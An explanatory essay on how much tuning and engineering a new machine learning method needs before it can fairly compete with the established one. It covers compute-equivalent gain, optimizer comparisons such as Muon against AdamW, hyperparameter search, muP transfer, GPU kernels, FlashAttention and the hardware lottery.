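# How much engineering a new machine learning paradigm needs before it performs well, and what then limits it

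## What a paradigm change is, and how learning methods are compared

In machine learning, programs acquire their abilities from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A paradigm is a family of learning methods that share a type of architecture, a training signal and a way of getting data. The dominant one in 2026 is the transformer pre-trained on text, a neural network that learns by predicting the next piece of a very large body of writing. Researchers regularly propose replacements for parts of it, and a few hope to replace all of it. They usually compare a new method with an established one that has been tuned for years and has software and chips suited to it. A poor early result may therefore reflect either missing engineering or a bad idea, and it is hard to tell which.

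### Models, training and compute

A model here is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. The adjustable strengths of these connections are called weights, or parameters, and are set by training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a process in which the model works through billions or trillions of examples and an algorithm adjusts the connections when it makes mistakes. The report divides training into pre-training, which gives a model broad knowledge and takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more, and post-training, which refines this base model for particular uses.

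The loss is a number used in training to measure how wrong a model is. Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and give every possible next token a probability. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1 in 10 has a loss of 2.3, and halving that probability raises the loss to 3.0. Lower is better, but no model reaches zero on real text because writing is never fully predictable.

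The optimizer is the rule that turns errors into changes of the weights. Most language models have used one by the name of AdamW, whose update Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, write as

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · m(t) / (√v(t) + ε) − η · λ · w(t)

Here w is a weight, t counts the steps, m is a running average of recent gradients (the gradient is the slope of the loss as that weight changes), v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training computes m and v as it runs. Settings that someone has to choose before the run starts are called hyperparameters. They include the learning rate η, which sets the size of each step, the weight decay λ, which pulls every weight a little towards zero, and the batch size, which is the number of tokens in each step.

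A recipe consists of the hyperparameters, the handling of the data, and the tricks that keep training stable. In their own runs, Wen and colleagues mixed web pages, program code and mathematical text, used sequences of 4,096 tokens, stored the weights at higher numerical precision than the intermediate results, and lowered the learning rate as training went on. Every method needs some recipe, so any comparison of two methods also compares their recipes.

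Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, use the common approximation C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Training a model with 1.2 billion weights on 24 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. That is more than half a million times the compute for the 1.2-billion-weight model, which is about the largest size at which Wen and colleagues had enough compute to compare optimizers carefully.

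### What a scaling law states

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as compute, data or model size grows. Ho and colleagues start from a well-known one that Hoffmann and others published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. E is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of the text and which training cannot remove. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data. Researchers train many models of different sizes, fit the constants A, B, α and β to the results, and use the formula to predict the loss of runs they have not yet done.

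Since compute is roughly 6ND, a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade a larger model against more data. In the 2022 fit, the best balance was about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that researchers call Chinchilla-optimal after the model that demonstrated it. If the developer always chooses the best balance, the loss depends on compute alone and follows L = E + K/C^γ, where K is a constant and γ = αβ/(α+β). On logarithmic axes, the loss above E falls in a straight line as compute grows, and the line's steepness is γ. Returns diminish quickly. With an illustrative γ of 0.15, ten times the compute removes only about 29% of the loss above E.

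A scaling law describes one method with one recipe, so changing the architecture or improving the recipe can change the line. The law also does not show whether a lower loss makes a model more useful for a given job. Researchers have to measure that separately on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

### Compute-equivalent gain

Few people can judge whether the difference between a loss of 2.80 and one of 2.85 is large. The compute-equivalent gain expresses this difference as a multiple of compute. If the old method needs 3 times as much compute as the new one to reach the same loss, the gain is 3.

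*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term for improvements that developers add after the initial training, such as teaching a model to use a calculator. Its procedure also works for other changes. Researchers train the old version with compute C, using the best available method, and measure what the new version achieves with the same C. They then estimate the compute C′ at which the old version would have matched that result, and divide C′ by C.

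C′ is hard to measure directly because researchers rarely train the old method with several times the compute. Instead, they estimate C′ from a scaling law or settle for a lower bound, as Davidson and colleagues often did. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-weight model with access to tools such as a search engine, outscored the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on some tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests exceeded 20.

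Measured gains are also very sensitive to small errors in the loss. If γ is again 0.15 and the old method ends 1.0 above the irreducible loss, a new method with a true gain of 3 would end about 0.85 above it. If badly chosen hyperparameters add 0.02 to the new method's loss, the measured gain drops to about 2.5, and if they add 0.15, the gain disappears. When scaling curves are flat, modest tuning mistakes therefore cause large errors in the measured gain. These errors can go in either direction, since a badly tuned baseline (the version of the established method that a study uses for comparison) inflates the gain.

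A single number is also accurate only if the gain is the same at every scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes this case as a parallel shift of the line. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates advances that help at any compute budget from those that help only with more compute, for which the gain has to be a function of compute.

Which of two methods ranks higher can depend on whether they are given equal compute, data, running time or tuning. *When Does Muon Actually Win* (2026) compared AdamW with Muon, a newer optimizer, on two small language models and two image models. With equal data, Muon had lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons. With equal running time, Muon did better on images and AdamW on language, because Muon's computation took up more than half of the training time. With only one randomly drawn set of hyperparameters, the expected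 shortfall from the best result was 13.66% for Muon and 7.52% for AdamW. The running-time result probably depends a good deal on the implementation, since Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a proper implementation brought the extra computation of such optimizers below 10%. A claim that one method is "twice as efficient" therefore means little without knowing what was held equal and which implementations were used.

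### A ladder of changes

People use the word "paradigm" for changes of very different depth. It helps to rank them by how much of the established method each one keeps.

A new optimizer is the smallest change, because it replaces only the rule for updating the weights and keeps the architecture, the text and the prediction task. AdamW scales the step for each weight separately. Muon adjusts the step for a whole matrix of weights at once, so that no single direction dominates it. There is plenty of evidence on optimizers, but researchers still disagree. Wen and colleagues tested eleven optimizers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, tuning each one separately. Developers of new optimizers had mostly claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best speedup was 1.4 times, measured by the training tokens needed to reach a given loss, and it fell to 1.1 times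 at 1.2 billion weights. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) made a similar comparison on models of up to 720 million weights and recommended a partly different set of optimizers. It also found that the basic version of Muon did badly with small batches and that adding weight decay fixed this.

Nine months after the 1.1 result for Muon, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) improved on it in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*. They added a simple constraint that holds the overall size of each weight matrix, and of each step, constant. With this constraint, Muon kept a speedup of 20–30% at 1.2 billion weights, compared with about 10% for the ordinary version. This is one group's result, at a scale far below that of commercial models. Still, it shows that even a fair and careful comparison measures only the version of a method that existed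 at the time.

A new architecture is one rung higher. The standard example is the move from the LSTM (long short-term memory) network to the transformer after 2017. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. A transformer uses attention, a mechanism that lets each position draw directly on the relevant earlier ones, and it can process all the positions of a training text at once. Both can learn from the same text by the same task of predicting the next token. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained both under matched conditions and found that the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach one level of loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Most of the smaller changes they examined inside the transformer each reduced the compute needed by less than a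 factor of 2. The evidence on this rung is decent, but it comes from fewer cases, and the models in that experiment had under 30 million weights.

A new training signal changes what counts as success. In text prediction, the model learns to predict the next token in a document that somebody else wrote. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or coding problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Much of the training data therefore consists of the model's own attempts. But developers normally apply RLVR to a transformer already pre-trained on text, so it has extended the established paradigm more than displaced it.

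People disagree about whether compute-equivalent gain applies to changes this deep. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, puts RLVR among the changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". He considers these changes important, but not directly related to claims that training efficiency improves exponentially. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objects that a much smaller model with such training can match a larger base model without it, which is what an efficiency gain means. The objection seems right wherever a larger base model would eventually reach the same score. Where no realistic amount of text prediction would get there, C′ has no sensible value and the ratio is meaningless. Even when the ratio can be calculated, it may hold for only one task. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human judgements of its answers, a signal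 similar to RLVR's but not automatically checked. Davidson and colleagues estimated that this produced a gain above 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language benchmarks.

The largest kind of paradigm change is a new learning principle, and Byrnes is the clearest advocate of one. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that large language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, and that a later paradigm will learn more like the brain does, without that kind of imitation. He points out that children who grow up without a grammatical language can create one among themselves, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, but a language model trained without any grammatical text will not. He compares the later paradigm to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, without human games to copy.

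AlphaZero worked in closed worlds with exact rules, and nobody has a comparable system for open-ended intellectual work. Byrnes offers the human cortex as proof that a suitable algorithm exists, but he admits that no one knows how the cortex works and that existing simulations of it are toys. This rung therefore has no training curves, no recipe and no compute-equivalent gain, and a system that does not predict text would have no text-prediction loss to compare. We can only reason about it by analogy with optimizers, architectures and training signals, where there is evidence, and the analogy gets weaker with each rung.

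### Three questions that forecasts run together

"How much work will the next paradigm need?" sounds like one question. It contains at least three.

How long a new method takes to match the old one depends on the starting point, such as the first paper or the first impressive result. It also depends on what counts as a match, which, as the Muon comparison shows, varies with what is held equal. Finally, it depends on whether time is measured in calendar years or person-years. Three people working on an idea for ten years put in 30 person-years, while three hundred people working for one year put in 300.

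Once a method works, its progress depends on data, compute, engineering labour and further improvements in efficiency. The binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits progress, so that adding more of the others helps little. It may differ from the input that was short at the beginning. For example, a method can perform poorly for years until someone finds the right settings, then run out of suitable data a few months later.

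The size of the jump when a new method arrives is the gap between it and the old method when the new one first goes ahead, or first gets a serious budget. The jump can be small after a long wait or large after a short one. Much depends on hardware overhang, meaning installed computing capacity that the new method could use at once. If the method runs well on existing chips, its developers can go from a small experiment to a very large one without waiting for new hardware. If it runs badly on them, the same idea may take years to spread.

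Byrnes forecasts that brain-like learning will need little further work once it is visibly relevant and very little compute, and that it will produce a sudden jump. These predictions support one another in his account, but a reader could accept the low compute requirement and still expect years of debugging, or accept the short development time and still expect a shortage of some other input to keep the jump small.

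## Tuning: why a new method loses before its settings are found

A new method has no known good hyperparameters, so a first comparison often tests a few guessed settings against ones that researchers have refined over years of earlier runs. Researchers have studied this problem most closely for optimizers, the smallest kind of change, and less often for architectures and reinforcement learning. Nobody has measured it for a new learning principle, but a brain-like algorithm would also have settings to tune, which is one reason to doubt that it would need little further work once it looked promising.

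### How a search works

Researchers first choose which hyperparameters to vary and a range of values for each. In each trial, they train a model with one combination of values and score it on validation data, meaning examples kept out of training. After many trials, they test the best-scoring combination on fresh data. They can pick combinations at random, work through a grid, or use earlier results to choose the next one. Language models can now make that choice too. With LLMTuna, a tool released alongside *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), a model reads the scores so far, and often the training code, and proposes the next combination.

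Searching a full grid usually takes too much compute. For AdamW, Wen and colleagues varied eight hyperparameters, and a grid with five values of each would have 5^8, or about 390,000, combinations. Instead, they started near the values in the optimizer's original paper and changed one hyperparameter at a time. They tried every listed value of that hyperparameter, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and then moved on to the next. They cycled through the hyperparameters until no change helped. This takes far fewer runs than a full grid, but it can miss values that only work in combination.

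In one of these searches for AdamW, a longer warm-up (the opening phase, when the learning rate rises to its peak) lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and a smaller batch lowered it further to 3.263. If the loss began 1.0 above the irreducible level and γ is 0.15, as in the earlier example, these two changes together reduce the loss as much as about 27% more compute would. That is roughly the size of the differences between optimizers that such studies are designed to measure.

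Settings found for one method rarely suit another, because the same number has a different effect in each. The learning rate, for example, multiplies a step whose natural size depends on the optimizer. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical size of 0.2 to 0.4 for AdamW. With the original Muon, a weight matrix with A rows and B columns gets a step of typical size √(1/max(A, B)), which is about 0.016 for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. At AdamW's learning rate, Muon's steps on that matrix would be 13 to 26 times smaller than AdamW's, and someone who did not know this might conclude that Muon learns slowly.

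The best weight decay also differs between optimizers. Wen and colleagues found that it was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, an optimizer with a fairly similar update rule. The optimizer Kron beat AdamW only with a weight decay of about 0.5. Small tuning errors can also change the ranking. SOAP, which works on whole matrices as Muon does, beat a variant of AdamW on a 520-million-weight model, but doubling the learning rate from its best value erased that lead.

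### The expected best score

A single best score is not very informative if it depends on how long someone searched. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed reporting the expected best score as a function of the number of trials. If F(v) is the share of settings that score v or less, the chance that all of n random trials score v or less is F(v)^n, and the expected best score can be calculated from that.

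Suppose an old method scores between 60 and 80 depending on its settings, and a new method scores between 62 and 82, with every score in each range equally likely. On average, the scores from n random trials divide a 20-point range into n + 1 equal gaps, so the expected best score is one gap below the top, or the low end plus 20n/(n + 1).

The old method's expected score after 100 trials is 79.8. The new method's expected score after one trial is 72, so it seems nearly 8 points worse, although it is 2 points better whenever both get the same number of trials. Its expected score reaches 79.78 after eight trials and passes the old method's 79.8 with the ninth.

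Finding good settings may take more than nine trials, because real scores are seldom spread so evenly and good settings get harder to hit as the number of hyperparameters grows. If each hyperparameter has to fall in the right fifth of its range, one random draw in 125 succeeds on average with three hyperparameters, and about one in 78,000 with seven. Researchers may also get only one trial with a very large model.

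Dodge and colleagues showed the effect with real methods. They ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression, here a simple classifier based on word counts, and a convolutional neural network to grade the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than 10 trials, and the neural network with more, so a team that ran five trials would have drawn the opposite conclusion from one that ran fifty. In a second comparison, of three ways to represent words, the simplest was best with less than two hours of computing, a more elaborate one with six hours to a day, and the most computationally demanding with ten days.

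The curve needs no extra training, because researchers can estimate F from trials they have already run. The original estimate is somewhat too low because it treats the trials as if the same one could be drawn twice, a bias that *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) criticises. Drawing subsets of the finished trials without repeats avoids this bias. Reporting habits were a bigger obstacle at the time. Dodge and colleagues picked fifty papers at random from a 2018 conference on language processing and found that none reported all the details the team recommended.

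### What changes when both sides get the same tuning

Several older studies went back to an established method and tuned it more thoroughly. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) used a large automated search to tune several architectures. The standard LSTM, with suitable measures against memorising the training text, beat newer designs that had been reported to do better. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) kept ResNet-50, an image network from 2015, unchanged and updated only the training recipe. This raised its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, from around 76% with the usual recipe to 80.4%.

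In reinforcement learning, a method's performance can depend on implementation details. PPO largely replaced an older algorithm, TRPO, and researchers mostly credited its new rule for limiting the size of each update. But PPO's code also contained details that the theory barely mentioned, such as how it scaled rewards. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues ran ablations on these details in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) and found that they accounted for most of PPO's advantage over TRPO.

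In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tried many published changes to the transformer within one code base. Most brought no meaningful improvement, and those that did were mostly minor changes or ones developed in that same code base. A change may have failed because it was never any good, or because the new code base lacked a setting that had made it work.

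The optimizer studies are more recent and better controlled. Several papers on new optimizers trained their AdamW baseline with the learning rate from the GPT-3 recipe. When Wen and colleagues retuned only the learning rate on a model with 100 million weights, AdamW became up to twice as fast. A badly chosen learning rate in the baseline could explain even a claimed twofold speedup. The SOAP paper used a separate search for its baseline's settings, and its claimed speedup of 1.4 times came closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

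Even careful tuning can mislead if another part of the training setup is faulty. The developers of the Sophia optimizer tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than normal. With proper shuffling, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia on models below half a billion weights.

Hardware has a similar effect. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* ranked two relatives of AdamW above Muon, while Wen and colleagues ranked Muon higher. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference largely to batch size. They had the equivalent of about twelve GPUs and used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, while the other group worked mainly with one to eight GPUs and tuned most thoroughly with batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens. Small batches give noisy gradients, and the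 two relatives of AdamW average out noise well. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from one of the two groups, which calls it an initial investigation.

The newest large comparison outside pure language modelling is AlgoPerf, a benchmark that measures how quickly a training algorithm reaches a target score on fixed hardware. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled et al., 2026) reports results for 13 entries on nine tasks, including speech recognition, translation and medical imaging. Each entry had to use the same hyperparameters on every task, except for the batch size. A version of AdamW that needs no learning-rate schedule came first.

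The second-place entry used AdEMAMix, a newer optimizer that adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to AdamW. The entry phased in the slow average over 500,000 steps, but the training runs lasted only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps. The slow average was therefore hardly used, and the entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. An entry that did use the slow average came twelfth, although it was faster than the baseline on language modelling.

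Kasimbeg and colleagues also tried 100 random settings for each of four optimizers. The score in the table is the allowed time divided by the time needed to reach the target, averaged over the nine tasks, so a setting that reached every target in half the allowed time would score 2. A setting failed if its score was 0.2 or less. NAdamW is closely related to AdamW, and DiLoCo runs AdamW inside a second, slower loop of updates.

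| Optimizer | Hyperparameters varied | Settings that failed | Best single setting for all tasks | Best setting for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 4 | 1% | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| NAdamW | 3 | 70% | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Muon | 5 | 71% | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 85% | 0.58 | 1.40 |

Muon is clearly the best of the four if someone tunes it for each task, but slightly worse than NAdamW if one setting has to be used for all nine tasks. With five trials or fewer, DiLoCo has the best expected score, because almost any setting works. At Muon's failure rate, a researcher needs nine random trials to have a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. AdEMAMix needs 19. These rates depend on how wide a range the researchers searched, and some of the finishing times are extrapolations. NAdamW, an older method, fails about as often as Muon in the table, but people already know which of its settings work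 well.

So far, most of these errors have favoured the new method, as one would expect when its inventors run the comparison, because they have every reason to tune their own method and little reason to tune the baseline. The opposite error is harder to find in print, because people rarely publish a method they gave up on. Work at Nvidia shows how it can happen. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) first used SOAP's standard implementation, which saves time by refreshing part of its calculation only every ten steps or so, and leaves out the newest gradient when it does. On a model of 621 million weights, the loss oscillated and then settled. At 8 billion weights, training diverged and the result was much worse than AdamW's.

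They traced the trouble to outdated gradient information. Refreshing the calculation at every step removed the loss spikes and brought SOAP level with Muon, but only when the calculation included the newest gradient. A further change to SOAP's statistics put it slightly ahead. The first 8-billion-weight run, taken alone, would have been good but misleading evidence that SOAP does not scale.

### Muon, from speed contests to a trillion weights

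The optimizer Muon is the best-documented case of a new method that needed fixes as it was scaled up. Keller Jordan and others developed it in 2024 in contests to train a small image classifier or language model to a fixed score as fast as possible. These contests are a weak test of an optimizer because, as Kasimbeg and colleagues point out, entrants in the language-model contest may change the architecture as well as the optimizer, and the runs are short.

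In February 2025, Liu and colleagues at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, reported that Muon's lead over AdamW shrank as they increased the model size and the number of training tokens. The weights and layer outputs kept growing until they were too large for the 16-bit number format to represent precisely. To fix this, the researchers added weight decay, which AdamW already had and the original Muon lacked. In a test on a model with 800 million weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, plain Muon learned faster at first but then lost its advantage, while Muon with weight decay finished ahead of both plain Muon and AdamW.

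Liu and colleagues also had to correct Muon's step size. Because the step depends on the shape of the matrix, large matrices changed too little and small ones too much, which could make training unstable. They multiplied each step by 0.2 × √max(A, B), which cancels the effect of shape and brings the step to about the size of AdamW's. Muon could then use the learning rate and weight decay already found for AdamW, which avoided a new search. Muon also needs each weight matrix in one piece, while existing training software splits matrices across chips, so the team wrote a new distributed version.

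With these changes, Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss on models of 0.4 to 1.5 billion weights. Moonshot then used it to train Moonlight, a 16-billion-weight model, on 5.7 trillion tokens. After 1.2 trillion tokens, Moonlight scored 37.2 on a programming test, compared with 29.3 for an identical model trained with AdamW. The two models scored almost the same on a broad knowledge test.

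The 52% figure implies a speedup of almost 2 times, well above the 1.1 to 1.4 times that Wen and colleagues found. Poor tuning of AdamW doesn't obviously explain the gap, since Liu and colleagues ran a grid search for AdamW and used the resulting settings for Muon. The gap remains unexplained, though Wen and colleagues used more data per weight in some of their runs, and the two groups also used different data and batch sizes.

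Moonshot also found that fine-tuning with Muon brought no significant advantage when the model had been pre-trained with AdamW. Muon worked best when used for both pre-training and fine-tuning. Most existing models were pre-trained with AdamW, so anyone who tries Muon on one of them will probably be disappointed, even if Muon is a good optimizer.

Kimi K2 followed in July 2025, with about a trillion weights, of which some 32 billion are active for any one token. During its development, the attention scores, which set how much each earlier token counts, grew so large that they threatened to make training unstable. Moonshot's engineers added a rule that shrinks the weights behind these scores whenever a score passes a limit, and called the result MuonClip. They reported training on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. *MeqMuon* (2026) reports that Kimi K2 kept the step-size factor of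 0.2 and that DeepSeek's V4 model uses 0.18.

This took less than a year from the first contests, but Muon replaces only the update rule, and a well-funded company worked on it. Tuning continued in 2026, when two Muon entries in the AlgoPerf benchmark scored 0.28 and 0.42 overall. Kasimbeg and colleagues swapped the entries' parts one at a time and found that better hyperparameters accounted for 0.109 of the difference, and dividing the work better among the chips for only 0.017.

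Muon has since done well in larger tests. Wen and colleagues had extrapolated from models of at most 1.2 billion weights and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. Khona and colleagues trained a 72-billion-weight model, with 8 billion weights active per token, on a trillion tokens, and Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW, even with twice the batch size. The model trained with Muon also scored higher on programming but lower on mathematics. The prediction now looks too pessimistic, although this result does not strictly refute it, because the prediction was for ordinary dense models and much smaller batches. Khona and colleagues also matched the optimizers' step sizes instead of tuning each one.

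### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Developers of large models cannot run a hundred trials at full size, so they search for good settings on small models and reuse them on the large one. With the usual conventions, the settings don't transfer exactly, because the best learning rate shifts as a network gets wider. The same learning rate changes a wide layer's weights by a different proportion than a narrow layer's.

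Maximal update parametrization, or muP, corrects for this. It scales the spread of the initial weights and the learning rate of each hidden weight matrix with the width, so that each step changes the weights by about the same proportion at any width. To go from a width of 256 to 4,096, a developer divides the learning rate of those matrices by 16 and keeps the learning rate of vector-like weights the same.

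Tuning a small model and reusing its settings on a large one can save a lot of compute. In the original demonstration (2021), Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues tuned a 40-million-weight model and used the settings for a 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3. The search used 7% as much compute as the final pre-training run, whereas a single trial at full size would have used as much as the run itself. The resulting model beat the published results for GPT-3 at that size. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) notes that later experiments went up to 10 billion weights.

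*Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) points out, however, that muP's theory mainly describes the beginning of training, when the weights are still close to their initial values. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) found that the theory's assumptions hold only briefly in language-model training, and that weight decay keeps the steps in proportion for the rest of the run. They think muP works mostly as a hidden form of warm-up, and that a modified warm-up schedule could largely replace it.

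*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also cites several studies in which muP helped mainly early in training unless the developers adjusted the weight decay. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) found that hyperparameter transfer became less reliable when data grew along with the model, and left open how to set the weight decay in that case.

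Fitting a curve is an alternative that needs less theory. Wen and colleagues searched for the best settings at 12 combinations of model size and amount of data, then fitted a formula for how each sensitive hyperparameter changes with both. They checked the formula against a full search for AdamW on a model with 1.2 billion weights, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best loss that search found. But this approach took 12 searches for each optimizer, and it only works if the new method already trains well at small sizes.

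Both shortcuts are therefore least useful to the methods that most need them. Researchers have extended muP to other optimizers and architectures, using new derivations or experiments to find the scaling rules for each. A method from an unfamiliar family has no such rules at first, so its developers have to work them out or run trials at close to full size.

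## Software and chips built for the established method

Good hyperparameters help a new method learn more from each operation. How fast those operations run is a separate matter, and here the established method has another head start, because engineers have spent years fitting chips and software to it. The length of a training run is

training time = FLOP / (number of chips × peak speed × utilization)

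A chip's peak speed is the number of operations per second its manufacturer quotes, and utilization is the share of that speed a run achieves. Suppose an established method needs 10^24 FLOP and runs at 40% utilization on 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second. It finishes in about 29 days. A new method needs a third of the FLOP but reaches only 10% utilization because its software is immature, so it takes about 39 days on the same chips, or 1.33 times as long. It would need 13.3% utilization to match the established method's time, and at equal utilization it would be three times as fast.

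Utilization cannot exceed 100%, so on the same chips, better software could speed up the old method by at most 2.5 times and the new one by at most 10 times. The practical limits are lower because data has to move between chips and in and out of memory. The quoted peak also normally refers to matrix multiplication, and most AI chips do other arithmetic far more slowly. A method that relies on other arithmetic may therefore stay at a few percent of the peak until somebody builds a different chip.

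### From an algorithm to a finished run

Most of the computation in a transformer is matrix multiplication. GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips on which most models train) and Google's TPUs have special circuits that speed it up. A new method loses this speed advantage if its central operations don't reduce to matrix multiplication.

Each operation then needs a kernel, a low-level program that carries it out on a particular chip. Standard libraries offer general-purpose kernels for most operations, but these can be slow. For *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) needed to pick the 16 highest scores out of each row of 1,024. On their test data, this took 3,970 microseconds with the routine in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, and 779 with their own kernel.

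The lack of a fast kernel can also lead developers to reject a design. *MIRTH* (2026) describes a robot-control model whose developers considered letting the tokens for planned movements attend to one another in both directions, which would have meant giving up FlashAttention, the standard fast attention kernel. They found a negligible difference in performance and kept one-directional attention because it trained much faster.

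A compiler translates the researcher's code into kernels. *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019) explains that the development of AI chips has favoured compilers that heavily optimise a few large, monolithic kernels. A method that needs something slightly different may be compiled into a series of small generic kernels, each of which reads its input from memory and writes its result back.

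Methods are often slow because of this memory traffic. A modern GPU can do hundreds of operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory, so an operation that does little work per byte is memory-bound, leaving the arithmetic circuits idle while data arrives. In the sparse attention that Lai and colleagues designed, each position in a text attends to only a few selected blocks of earlier text. A kernel that goes through the positions in turn, fetching the selected blocks for each, does about 16 operations per byte. Going through the blocks instead, and gathering all the positions that selected each one, gives the same result and raises this to about 85.

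Large training runs also spread the work over many chips, and existing software splits it in ways that suit existing methods, so Muon needed a new distributed version. Older recurrent networks such as the LSTM had a worse problem because they had to process the tokens in a sequence one at a time.

The last step is serving, which means running the finished model for users. Serving also matters for training, since in RLVR the model has to generate its own attempts. Serving software relies on prefix caching, which reuses the work already done on repeated text, such as the earlier turns of a conversation. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the announcement of a model with 2.8 trillion weights, reports that more than 90% of the input in coding work comes from the cache. Moonshot charges $0.30 per million tokens for cached input and $3.00 for new input, so the average price at a 90% cache rate is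 $0.57. If prices follow costs, input would be about five times as expensive with a method that could not use a cache.

### FlashAttention

Engineers also keep improving the kernels for the established method, so new methods have to compete with a baseline that keeps getting faster. In attention, each token has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. Multiplying a token's query by the keys of the earlier tokens gives a score for each of them. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and scales them to sum to one. The output is the average of the values, weighted by the scaled scores.

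Attention over N tokens produces about N² scores. For 8,192 tokens, a single attention head (one of many copies of this calculation that run side by side) produces 67 million scores, which take 134 megabytes at two bytes each. The head's queries, keys, values and outputs together take only about 8 megabytes if each vector has 128 entries. A plain implementation writes all the scores to main memory and reads them back.

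FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and others published in 2022, avoids storing them. It loads a block of keys and values into the small, fast memory on the chip, calculates that block's scores there, and keeps only a running result. Let Z1 and Z2 be the sums of the exponentiated scores in two blocks, and o1 and o2 the weighted averages of their values. The result for both blocks together is

o = (Z1 · o1 + Z2 · o2) / (Z1 + Z2)

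Adding one block after another in this way gives the same attention output as before, apart from rounding. The speedup comes from moving less data.

FlashAttention raised the speed that every rival has to match, so a replacement that could keep up with plain attention might still be slower than FlashAttention. Rivals that closely resemble attention can use the same improvement, as Lai and colleagues did when they built their sparse kernel on FlashAttention's basic structure. Methods that work differently need new kernels written from scratch.

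### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) named this problem in *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks, a much deeper change than a new kind of attention. Backpropagation, which calculates the gradients in these networks, goes back to the 1960s, and by 1989 researchers had used it to train deep image networks. The field accepted deep networks as promising only about three decades after most of the components existed.

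Hooker attributes much of this delay to the ordinary processors of the time, which were poor at matrix multiplication because all data had to pass through a narrow channel to memory. Special chips for neural networks appeared in the 1990s but had too few buyers to survive. In the 2000s, researchers began training networks on GPUs, which companies had developed for video games and other graphics. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

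Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers mostly worked in LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suit logic but are awkward for neural networks.

Barham and Isard argue that machine learning still has this problem. Hardware, compilers and programming languages all depend on one another's assumptions, and many people who depart from them give up because acceptable speed is so hard to get. They tested capsule networks, a 2017 design for image recognition that groups units into capsules and sends each capsule's output to the higher-level capsules that agree with it. This should help the network recognise rotated objects and the arrangement of their parts. Hooker reports that they found capsule operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors, but performance dropped sharply on GPUs and TPUs.

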